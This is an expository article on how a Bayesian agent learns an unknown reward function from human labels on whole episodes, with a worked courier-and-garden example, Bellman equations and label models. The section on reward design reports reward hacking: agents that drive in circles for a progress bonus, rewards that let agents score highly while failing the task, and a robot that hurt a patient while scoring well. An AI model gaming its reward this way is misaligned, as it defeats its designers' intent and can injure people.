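# Learning a reward function from human labels on whole episodes while uncertain about the reward

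## Unknown rewards and labelled episodes

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. In the standard form, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after every action and learns to maximise the total. Many tasks have no such number, but a person can often say afterwards how an attempt went. One branch of the field studies agents that learn only from these judgements, which give a verdict, grade or score for the whole attempt and no feedback on individual actions. Such an agent has to work out what the person values and keep acting while it is still unsure. A Bayesian agent handles this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each reward function the person might have in mind and revising those probabilities after every judgement.

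### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) defines with five parts. The states $S$ are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions $A$ are what it can do there. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps before a new episode starts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

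One run from a start state to the end is an episode, and the full record of its states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the per-step rewards along it:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this isn't necessary when the problem's horizon is fixed and known.

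A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Chance affects what happens, so the same policy can produce different trajectories, and its value $V^{\pi}$ is the return it earns on average. The optimal policy has the highest value, $V^{*}$. Regret adds up what the agent loses by following other policies along the way. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ and the same start each time,

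$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{*} - V^{\pi_k} \right).$$

If an agent finds the best policy after a thousand episodes, its regret still includes the losses from those episodes. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

In a Markov decision process the agent sees the state it is in, but in a partially observable one it sees only an observation that depends on the state and may be noisy. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is just in front of it. Such an agent needs a belief, a probability distribution over the things it cannot see. An unknown reward function can be treated the same way, because it is also hidden and the observations give some information about it. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) does this by replacing the reward function in a partially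 observable process with a finite set of candidate reward functions.

Bayes' rule says how evidence changes a belief. If $P(r)$ is the probability of candidate $r$ before the evidence $e$ arrives, the probability afterwards is

$$P(r \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(e \mid r')\,P(r')}.$$

Each candidate reward function gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the evidence. If there are two candidates, each with probability one half, and the evidence is three times as probable under the first, the first candidate's probability rises to three quarters. The denominator in Bayes' rule only makes the new probabilities sum to one.

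### Why nobody writes the reward down

Engineers can struggle to state what they want a robot to do, and driving is a good example. A driving reward has to combine progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car into one number, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators would weigh these differently. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran simple checks on published reward functions for driving. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives half its route and then crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. They also calculated how rare crashes had to be before each function favoured driving over staying parked. All nine favoured driving even at some crash rates higher than their rough estimate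 for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game.

The experts' method was part of the problem. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts at work and found that they tended to judge each state and action on its own. But the learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so rewards that look sensible individually can lead to behaviour nobody wanted. For instance, an agent given a small bonus for progress can learn to drive in circles to collect it repeatedly. This is commonly called reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward.

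Language models now write many reward functions, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods of this kind, describes their rewards as typically far better than human-written ones. The process is still trial and error, in which the model proposes reward code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Reward hacking also persists. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from two such systems over 20 robot-hand tasks and found that 10.4% of one system's rewards and 4.7% of the other's led agents to score highly while failing the task. In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Drafting rewards faster helps only if somebody can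 tell which drafts are good, which again requires judging behaviour.

### Judging a finished episode

It is often easier to judge a whole episode than to assign a reward to each action. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes, where it is hard to score each movement of the gripper but easy to judge the final pile. Efroni and colleagues stress the work involved in labelling driving. A person asked to score every state and action of a drive might refuse or take too long to be useful, whereas one score for the whole drive is a reasonable request. They add that repeated questions can change the answers, since software users may grow more negative about a product the more they are asked about it.

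In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this intuition as an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves. The agent, rather than the person, also has to work out which actions led to the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. Leike and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it.

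The assumption is weaker when what matters is hard to see, so an episode label is most useful when failure is visible at the end. *A Bird's-Eye View* had two of its authors rate clips of robot behaviour. They agreed well on whether the robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether it had done so in a natural way (0.54). Their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely for simple manipulation (0.78) but only loosely for assistive care (0.36), where success can depend on contact forces that video doesn't show. The study had only two raters, but the pattern is plausible.

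Folding clothes began as a thought experiment, but robots now learn to do it in practice. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes, using one success-or-failure label per episode alongside human demonstrations and corrections. They used a fixed rule to turn the label into per-step rewards: −1 for each step before the last, 0 for the last step of a success and a large penalty for the last step of a failure. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that robots trained with the same method folded clothes successfully in 110 of 120 trials, while those trained with a newer method that pools the experience of 16 robots succeeded in 118.

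The label alone does not imply this recipe, because "success" doesn't show whether the person minds a slow fold. The engineers decided that speed was good and wrote that into the reward. An agent uncertain about the reward would treat the penalty for a wasted second as another unknown to learn.

### Kinds of label, and other kinds of feedback

Episode labels come in three main forms:

- A verdict says good or bad. Chatterji and colleagues study this case, in which each episode yields at most one yes-or-no answer.
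- A grade places the episode on a short scale. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, use levels from 0 to $K-1$ (here $K$ counts the levels). They argue that grades carry more information than a verdict and are easier for people to give than an exact number.
- A numerical score measures the return itself. Efroni and colleagues assume that the agent receives the sum of the rewards in the episode, each of which may vary randomly around its average.

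Even an exact score for a whole episode doesn't determine the reward for each step. A two-step episode with a score of 7 may have earned 7 and then 0, or 3 and then 4. These possibilities can be distinguished only by scoring other episodes with a different mix of steps.

People can also teach an agent in other ways, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies in a survey of 141 papers. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent infers the goal, so the person must be able to do the task well. Step-by-step scores attach a number to each action, and are the most precise signal but the most tiring to give. In a comparison, the person says which of two trajectories is better, but not whether either is good.

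Comparisons are the main alternative to episode labels and are sometimes more convenient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short video clips. They chose comparisons because they found that, in some domains, people could compare clips more easily than give an absolute score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people prefer. The practice then spread to training language models. Episode labels still have an advantage when attempts happen one at a time in the physical world, because the person may have only the latest result in front of them.

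Papers on episode labels differ in what the agent tries to maximise. For Chatterji and colleagues it is the expected number of good verdicts, and for Elahi and colleagues the expected grade, so in both cases the label itself is the goal. For Efroni and colleagues the goal is the return, and the score is a noisy measurement of it. An agent with a belief about the reward normally fits this last view, because it treats the label as evidence about what the person values. A good label for a bad episode is then an error in the evidence, not a success. The two goals tend to favour similar behaviour as long as labels are honest and fairly accurate, but they can favour different behaviour when labels are wrong.

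### The learning loop

Learning proceeds in a cycle, one turn per episode:

1. The agent follows its current policy for $H$ steps and produces a trajectory.
2. The person labels the trajectory.
3. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with the trajectory and its label as the evidence.
4. The agent chooses a policy for the next episode in the light of the new belief.

Step 3 needs a label model, which gives the assumed probability of each possible label given the trajectory and a candidate reward. Step 4 is harder than it looks because the next policy determines both the reward the agent receives and what it can learn from the next label.

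Other methods follow much the same cycle but carry different information from one round to the next. Leike and colleagues train a reward model, a fitted function that predicts reward, and let an ordinary learning algorithm maximise it. Chatterji and colleagues keep a best estimate and a margin of error. In each round, Amin and colleagues retrain the original pre-trained network on all the data gathered so far for the task, because they found that this avoided drift. A full belief keeps more information than any of these, since it records which candidates are still possible and how probable each one is. It also takes more computation, and the amount grows with the number of candidates.

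The agent has to know some things from the start, most importantly the candidate rewards. These may form a short list, as in Armstrong's set-up, or a continuous family. Elahi and colleagues use a continuous family. They assume that every trajectory has a known list of numerical features with unknown weights, and they bound the size of the weights in advance. Under Bayes' rule, a reward function with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the labels are, so if the person's real reward is missing from the candidates, the agent will settle on something else.

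The transitions are often known too. Elahi and colleagues assume this, so the agent only has to learn the reward. Efroni and colleagues treat both known and unknown transitions, and Chatterji and colleagues have the agent estimate the transitions by counting how often each action led to each state. Most of this work also assumes that the person's reward stays the same across episodes, so old labels remain good evidence.

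### A courier and a garden

A small example contains most of these pieces. Each morning a courier robot carries a parcel and chooses between the road and a path through a garden. The road is worth 6. The garden path is worth 10 if the garden's owner does not mind the robot passing through, and −10 if the owner does. The robot initially considers the two possibilities equally likely.

| | Owner does not mind | Owner minds |
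|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worth of the road | 6 | 6 |
| Worth of the garden path | +10 | −10 |
| Chance of a good label after the garden | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each morning is one episode with a single decision, so the horizon is 1. The table's two columns are the two candidate reward functions. The robot knows the values in both columns but not which column is true, and it never observes the +10 or the −10. After a garden morning it receives one label, good or bad, which is right 90% of the time. It also receives a label after a road morning, but the probabilities of that label are the same whether or not the owner minds, so the robot learns nothing about the garden from it. The owner's attitude does not change.

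Regret depends on that column. If the owner does not mind, the garden is the best choice and each morning on the road adds 4 to the regret. If the owner minds, the road is best and each morning in the garden adds 16.

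## Making the belief about the reward part of the state

The courier robot starts every morning in the same physical state, at the same depot with the same two routes, but its best route can change as it receives labels. After a good label for a garden morning, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the owner does not mind from 0.5 to 0.9. The garden path's expected reward is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, more than the road's 6. After a bad label, the probability falls to 0.1 and the garden path's expected reward is −8. A policy that depends only on the physical state has to pick the same route in both cases.

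The standard remedy is to treat the belief about the reward as part of the state. This turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process with probabilities the agent can calculate, so ordinary planning methods can in principle solve it.

### Building the larger process

Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of candidate reward functions, $r_1, \dots, r_m$. Its belief $b = (b_1, \dots, b_m)$ gives each candidate a probability. The new state is the pair $(s, b)$, called the belief state. Some papers call it a hyper-state or an information state.

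The agent never observes the reward for a step, so it plans with the expected reward under its belief:

$$\bar r_b(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, r_i(s,a).$$

If $b$ is the probability that the owner does not mind, the courier's expected reward for taking the garden path is $10b - 10(1-b) = 20b - 10$.

During an episode an action moves the physical state from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and $b$ stays where it is. The agent already knows the transitions, so watching them tells it nothing about the reward. The belief moves only when the episode ends and the person labels the trajectory $\tau$. Before the label arrives, the agent can predict it by averaging the label model over the candidates:

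$$P(y \mid \tau, b) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, P(y \mid \tau, r_i).$$

Once the agent sees the label $y$, it computes a new belief $B(b, \tau, y)$ using Bayes' rule, with this average as the denominator. The agent cannot be sure which label it will get, but the same belief, trajectory and label always lead to the same new belief. Murphy builds this into the transition probabilities of the larger process with a factor that equals 1 for the belief Bayes' rule produces and 0 for every other belief.

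The Bellman equation then defines the best achievable value. It sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of whatever state comes next. Let $V_k(s,b)$ be the best expected total when $k$ episodes remain, including the current one, with $V_0 = 0$. On every step before the last of an episode,

$$V_k(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\, \bar r_b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s', b) \Big],$$

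and on the last step, after which the label arrives and the world resets to $s_1$,

$$V_k(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\, \bar r_b(s,a) + \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tau, b)\, V_{k-1}\big(s_1, B(b,\tau,y)\big) \Big].$$

The first equation is ordinary planning with a fixed belief. The second accounts for all the value of learning, where each possible label leads to a different belief and so to a different future.

In these equations, $s$ must include the step number and a record of the episode so far, as well as the agent's present situation, because the label depends on the whole trajectory. If the label depends only on the return, this record can be just a running total of the reward under each candidate reward function. The courier makes one decision per episode, so it needs no record.

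### Why the process is Markov again

*Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the original difficulty as a confounding variable: an unknown parameter affects everything the agent sees, so earlier observations help to predict later ones and the Markov property usually fails. Adding the belief repairs this because the past matters for predicting labels only through the belief. For a new trajectory $\tau$,

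$$P(y \mid \tau, \text{history}) = \sum_{i} P(r_i \mid \text{history})\, P(y \mid \tau, r_i),$$

and the first factor in the sum is the belief. Two histories that produce the same belief therefore have the same future. A courier that has received good, bad and good labels for three garden mornings holds the belief 0.9, exactly as it would after one good label, and it can forget the difference.

The argument requires errors in different labels to be independent once the trajectory and the true reward are fixed. If the garden's owner is sometimes in a bad mood for a week, yesterday's bad label helps predict today's in a way that the belief about the reward doesn't capture. The agent would then need a belief about the mood too.

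The value of a state now depends on what the agent knows as well as where it is. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) centres its method on this. In its method, a belief state can have a high value simply because the agent knows precisely how to collect reward there. With four mornings left, the courier at its depot can expect a reward of 35.3 if its belief is 0.9 and 24 if its belief is 0.5.

Equivalently, the true reward can be treated as a hidden part of the state, so that the full state is $(s, i)$, where $i$ is the number of the correct candidate. The agent sees $s$ but never $i$, its actions cannot change $i$, and labels are noisy observations of $i$, so this is a partially observable process. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats unknown transition probabilities the same way. It notes that a partially observable process is itself a Markov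 decision process over beliefs, so the state is again $(s,b)$. The hidden-state view makes some extensions easier to see. In *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018), the hidden variable may cover the reward as well as the transitions, and it may change over time as long as the agent knows the rule by which it changes. This could describe a person whose tastes drift.

Armstrong's formulation scores every step of an episode by the belief the agent will hold at the end, whereas the Bellman equations above use the belief at the time of the action. For a Bayesian agent, the two give the same expected total, because its current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. The totals can differ for other learning processes, including ones the agent can influence.

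### From unknown transitions to unknown rewards

Van Hee (1978) traces this construction to Richard Bellman, who noticed in 1961 that a control problem with unknown transition probabilities becomes one with known probabilities if the state also includes a distribution over the unknown parameters. Martin (1967) wrote a book on such problems, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. Duff (2002) studied how to compute solutions in the thesis *Optimal learning*, which later papers usually cite for the name now in common use, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

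In the usual version, the agent is uncertain about where actions lead, and its belief can be a table of counts. Suppose a robot pushes a door and starts with a count of one for each outcome, open or shut. The Bayes update after each push just adds one to the count for the outcome that occurred. If the door opens on two of the first three pushes, the counts become 3 and 2, and the robot predicts that the next push will open the door with probability 3/5.

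The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) reports that most work in the field treats the reward function as known, because the dynamics are often hard to model in advance while domain knowledge determines the reward. That reasoning fails for tasks where nobody can write the reward down. The survey also covers unknown rewards, and the extension is easy when the agent sees a reward after every action. In the simplest case, each action in each state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent again keeps separate counts.

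Episode labels can make the agent's beliefs about different actions' rewards depend on each other. Suppose two actions are each worth 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and a person reports that an episode containing both was worth 1 in total. If the agent later learned that the first action is worth 1, it would know that the second is worth 0. Separate beliefs about the two actions can't express this dependence, so the agent has to keep probabilities for whole reward functions. It also gets fewer chances to learn than an agent with unknown transitions, which can revise its belief and its plan after every step. With known transitions and episode labels, the agent gets $K$ updates from $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, instead of $KH$, and it can't use an episode's label until that episode is over.

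### When uncertainty makes no difference

If an agent is uncertain about the reward and will get no more information about it, its best policy is the same as if it knew the reward function was the average $\bar r_b$.

The proof uses only the linearity of expectation. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times in an episode that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Under candidate $r_i$, the value of the policy is

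$$V^{\pi}_i = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The visit counts $d^{\pi}$ are the same for every candidate, because the transitions do not depend on the reward and the policy receives no hint about which candidate is true. Averaging over the belief and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_i b_i V^{\pi}_i = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a) \sum_i b_i\, r_i(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, \bar r_b(s,a).$$

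The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary problem with the known reward $\bar r_b$. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved a version of this for an agent that infers the reward by watching an expert. The agent gets no more evidence after the demonstrations, so it can find the mean reward and solve a single planning problem. The theorem also claims that the resulting policy minimises the expected $p$-norm of its losses across starting states, for any $p$. Linearity supports this claim when the losses are added together ($p = 1$). For other norms, the expected value also depends on whether large losses tend to occur together, which can't be determined from the mean reward. This doesn't affect the result about expected return, which is the one an agent needs here.

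The policy that is best on average may not be best under any candidate reward function. For example, a courier can cross either of two gardens or take the road, and knows that exactly one of the garden owners minds but not which. Each garden is worth 0 on average and the road is worth 6, so the courier should take the road, even though one of the gardens is certainly worth 10.

This shortcut doesn't work for unknown transitions, because transition probabilities multiply along a path, while rewards add. Suppose a robot must pass through two doors that are either both always open or both always locked, with equal probability. Its chance of getting through is one half. A model that uses the average transition probabilities treats the doors as independent, each with a 50% chance of being open, so it gives the robot only a one-quarter chance.

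For an agent that maximises expected return, uncertainty about the reward matters only if a future label could change a later choice. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, worked through an early example with known transitions and unknown rewards. A vendor called Joe can run a concession stand at five Boston Bruins hockey games, at a fixed cost of 161 dollars a game. He doesn't know the revenues, which depend on how the team did in the current game and the one before, but he expects them to average 156.40 dollars a game, so he should decline. A friend who has run a similar stand offers to sell him the figures from a single game that followed a tie. Silver calculated that Joe should pay up to 9.25 dollars for them, because they could reverse his decision. For instance, if that game was also a tie, any revenue above 205 dollars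 would make Joe accept the stand.

Risk aversion is the other way uncertainty can change behaviour. A courier with one morning left and a belief of 0.9 takes the garden if it cares only about the average, because the garden's average of 8 is higher than the road's. If it counts losses four times as heavily as gains, the garden scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and it takes the road even though labels can no longer help it.

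### Solving the courier's problem

At the start the garden is worth 0 on average and the road 6, so a courier that ignored future labels would take the road every morning and never learn about the garden. Taking the garden one morning lowers that morning's expected reward by 6, but it might reveal a better route for all later mornings.

Consider first a simple plan in which the robot tries the garden once and then commits to one route for good. The trial earns 0 on average. Good and bad labels are equally likely. After a good one the garden is worth 8 each morning, and after a bad one the robot takes the road for 6, so each later morning is worth 7 on average. With $n$ mornings in total the comparison is

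$$7(n-1) \quad \text{against} \quad 6n.$$

With 7 mornings both come to 42. With 8 the trial wins by 49 to 48, so it pays only from 8 mornings upwards.

Committing after one label throws something away, because the robot goes on receiving labels every time it uses the garden. The Bellman equation takes account of them. Let $g(b) = 0.1 + 0.8b$ be the probability of a good label after a garden morning. With $n$ mornings left,

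$$V_n(b) = \max\Big\{\, 6 + V_{n-1}(b),\;\; 20b - 10 + g(b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{+}) + \big(1-g(b)\big)\,V_{n-1}(b^{-}) \Big\},$$

where $V_0 = 0$, and the beliefs after a good and a bad label are

$$b^{+} = \frac{0.9\,b}{g(b)}, \qquad b^{-} = \frac{0.1\,b}{1-g(b)}.$$

The first term in the maximum is the value of taking the road, which doesn't change the belief. Starting from 0.5, one good label raises the belief to 0.9 and a second raises it to about 0.988, while a bad label cancels a good one. At a belief of 0.1, the road is best for all the horizons here, so the value is $6n$. Calculating upwards from a horizon of one morning gives the following values.

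| Mornings left | Belief 0.5, road first | Belief 0.5, garden first | Belief 0.9, best plan | Belief 0.988, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 9.76 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 17.08 | 19.51 |
| 3 | 18 | 14.54 | 26.16 | 29.39 |
| 4 | 24 | 22.08 | 35.34 | 39.26 |
| 5 | 30 | 29.67 | 44.51 | 49.16 |
| 6 | 36 | 37.26 | 53.71 | 59.05 |

Each entry comes from the row above it. For example, with four mornings left and a belief of 0.9, the garden earns 8 and brings a good label with probability 0.82, so the value is 8 + 0.82 × 29.39 + 0.18 × 18 = 35.34. With five mornings left and a belief of 0.5, trying the garden is worth half of 35.34 plus half of 24, or 29.67, slightly less than the road's 30. With six left, it is worth half of 44.51 plus half of 30, or 37.26, more than the road's 36, so the threshold falls from 8 mornings to 6.

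The difference comes from being able to leave the garden again. After a first good label with five mornings to go, a robot that commits to the garden has an expected reward of 5 × 8 = 40. A robot that keeps replanning switches to the road if its belief falls back to 0.5, where the road is better by 6 a morning. The belief first falls back to 0.5 after the next label with probability 0.18, leaving four mornings on the road, or after the third label from now with probability 0.0162, leaving two. Switching therefore adds 0.18 × 24 + 0.0162 × 12 = 4.51 to the 40, which gives the 44.51 in the table.

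In the original example, the plan that includes a trial reduces regret only if the owner does not mind. Over six mornings, always taking the road has a regret of 24 if the owner does not mind and 0 if the owner minds. The best plan has an expected regret of about 3.5 in the first case and 18.0 in the second, so its average is lower, 10.7 against 12. Van Hee notes that, except in trivial problems, no strategy is best for every value of the unknown parameter, and describes the prior as a set of weights for how much each value matters. If the robot initially thought the owner probably minds, it would need more mornings ahead of it to justify a trial.

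The value of a trial also depends on how accurate the labels are. If labels were right only 75% of the time, one "good" label would raise the belief to 0.75 and the garden would be worth 5, still less than the road. A single trial could therefore never change the robot's choice, and on its own it would have no value as information. Two "good" labels would raise the belief to 0.9, so the first trial could still be worth making if a second could follow. A planner that looks only one label ahead would not account for this.

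### Why exact solutions stop working

The courier's problem stays small because the belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of good and bad garden labels, so after $t$ garden mornings there are $t+1$ possible beliefs. Most problems don't simplify this way. In a task with four actions, ten steps and deterministic transitions, an episode can follow any of $4^{10}$ trajectories, slightly more than a million. With two possible labels, one episode has about 2.1 million outcomes and two episodes have about 4.4 trillion. Some outcomes lead to the same belief, since Bayes' rule ignores the order in which labels arrive, but with many candidates there may be little overlap. Random transitions add more trajectories. When the transitions themselves are unknown, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count up to $|S|^t$ reachable belief states after $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of physical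 states.

Replacing the beliefs with a grid is practical only when there are few candidate rewards. A belief over two candidates is a single number, so 101 points cover it in steps of 0.01. Ten candidates at the same spacing need about 4.3 trillion points. If the person's reward depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million candidates.

Ordinary planning saves work by calculating the value of a state once and reusing it whenever the agent returns to that state. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) point out in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never return to an earlier belief, so there is little to reuse. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues observe that planning for every possible belief is also wasteful, because the agent will meet only a few of them.

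Van Hee reports that Martin's early examples, with two states and two actions, already took a great deal of computing time, and that by 1973 other researchers were calling four states a moderate size. Faster computers have raised the limit on problem size but have not removed it. Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling*, found exact backward calculation feasible only for short horizons, and Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, still describe full Bayesian planning as typically intractable.

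A common shortcut is to plan as if the belief will never change, then update it when evidence arrives. Sorg and colleagues call the resulting planning problem the mean MDP. When only the reward is unknown, the agent plans for the average reward under its current belief and replans after each label. By the linearity result, this shortcut is exactly right if the agent will learn nothing more. The courier would take the road every morning, however many mornings remain. Ma and Lee, like Sorg and colleagues, start from the mean MDP and change its reward to encourage exploration. Other planners, such as the tree search in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), account for how the belief will change but examine only a sample of the possible futures.

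## How a label changes the belief

The courier's garden labels were right 90% of the time, whichever candidate was true. People's verdicts are rarely so uniform. A person calls a superb episode good almost every time but may go either way on a mediocre one, so the chance of each label should depend on the return. The label model describes this dependence, and a label affects the belief only through it. With two candidate rewards, the effect is clearest in terms of odds:

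$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid y)}{P(r_2 \mid y)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} \times \frac{P(y \mid \tau, r_1)}{P(y \mid \tau, r_2)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the label is equally probable under both candidates, the ratio is 1 and the belief does not change. When errors in different labels are independent, the labels' ratios multiply. The same rule lets an agent combine different kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops by giving each its own probability formula, all of which depend on the same hidden reward function.

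### Numerical scores

Suppose a person scores an episode by its return plus a random error. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the trajectory's features and $\theta$ their unknown weights, with $G(\tau) = \theta^\top \phi(\tau)$. The features can simply count how often the episode included each state and action, in which case the weights are the per-step rewards. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the label model is

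$$P(y \mid \tau, \theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y - \theta^\top\phi(\tau))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A Gaussian belief about $\theta$, with mean $m$ and covariance $C$, then stays Gaussian after every score. Writing $\phi$ for $\phi(\tau)$, the new mean and covariance are

$$m' = m + \frac{C\phi}{\phi^\top C \phi + \sigma^2}\,\big(y - \phi^\top m\big), \qquad C' = C - \frac{C\phi\phi^\top C}{\phi^\top C\phi + \sigma^2}.$$

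The mean moves in proportion to the gap between the score $y$ and the agent's prediction, and it moves less if the person's scores are noisy. The formula for $C'$ does not contain $y$, so the agent can calculate before the person gives a score how much that score will narrow its belief.

The two-step episode described earlier received a score of 7. If the agent starts with independent beliefs about the two rewards, each with mean 0 and variance 4, and the scoring error has variance 1, the score raises both means to about 3.1. It also reduces the variance of the two rewards' sum from 8 to 0.89. The variance of their difference remains 8, so the agent is as unsure as before about how the total is divided between the two steps.

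Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, use the same arithmetic without fixing a list of weights. Their robot learns to grasp objects from a person's numerical ratings, and its belief is a Gaussian process, which assumes that episodes with similar outcomes have similar rewards. If $R$ lists the ratings so far, $K$ holds the covariances between the rated outcomes with the rating noise $\beta$ added on its diagonal, and $k$ holds their covariances with a new outcome $o$, the predicted rating has

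$$\text{mean } k^\top K^{-1} R, \qquad \text{variance } k(o,o) - k^\top K^{-1}k + \beta.$$

A rating therefore sharpens the predictions for similar grasps and barely affects those for very different ones.

### Verdicts

For a good-or-bad verdict, the usual choice is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau, r) = \mu(G(\tau)), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

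Chatterji and colleagues replace the return with a weighted sum of trajectory features, $w^\top\phi(\tau)$. An episode is equally likely to get either label when its return or weighted sum is zero.

| Return | Chance of "good" | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Suppose an episode's return is 2 under one candidate reward function and −1 under the other, and the agent considers them equally likely. The label "good" has probability 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so it raises the first candidate's probability to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. If the agent then repeats the trajectory and the person labels it "bad", that label has probability 0.12 under the first candidate and 0.73 under the second, so the first candidate's probability falls to 0.35.

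The agent ends up with less belief in the first candidate than it started with, although it has received one good label and one bad. The courier's two labels cancelled because they were equally reliable. Here the good label favours the first candidate by 3.3 to 1, but the bad label favours the second by 6.1 to 1, because a bad label would be unlikely if the episode were worth 2, as it is under the first candidate.

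With a finite list of candidates, this multiplication is the whole update. With continuous weights, a Gaussian belief does not stay Gaussian after a verdict and the exact result has no simple formula. A standard approximation starts by finding the weights $\hat w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_q \log P(y_q \mid \tau_q, w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum penalises weights that predicted the labels badly. The last term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small and corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho$, so $\hat w$ is the most probable set of weights. The approximation then places a Gaussian there, with covariance

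$$\Big(\rho I + \sum_q \mu'\big(\hat w^\top\phi(\tau_q)\big)\,\phi(\tau_q)\phi(\tau_q)^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\mu'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. For a single unknown return with prior mean 0 and variance 1, one good label gives an approximate mean of 0.40 and variance of 0.81. The exact values are 0.41 and 0.83, so even after one label the approximation is close. A numerical score would need an error variance of nearly 5 to teach the agent as little.

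Chatterji and colleagues' margin of error around this fit has the same structure as the covariance above, but it uses the smallest slope possible anywhere instead of the slope at each past trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) also uses a worst-case slope. Its agent draws random weights from a widened Gaussian around the fit and plans as if those weights were the true ones.

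### When almost every label is good

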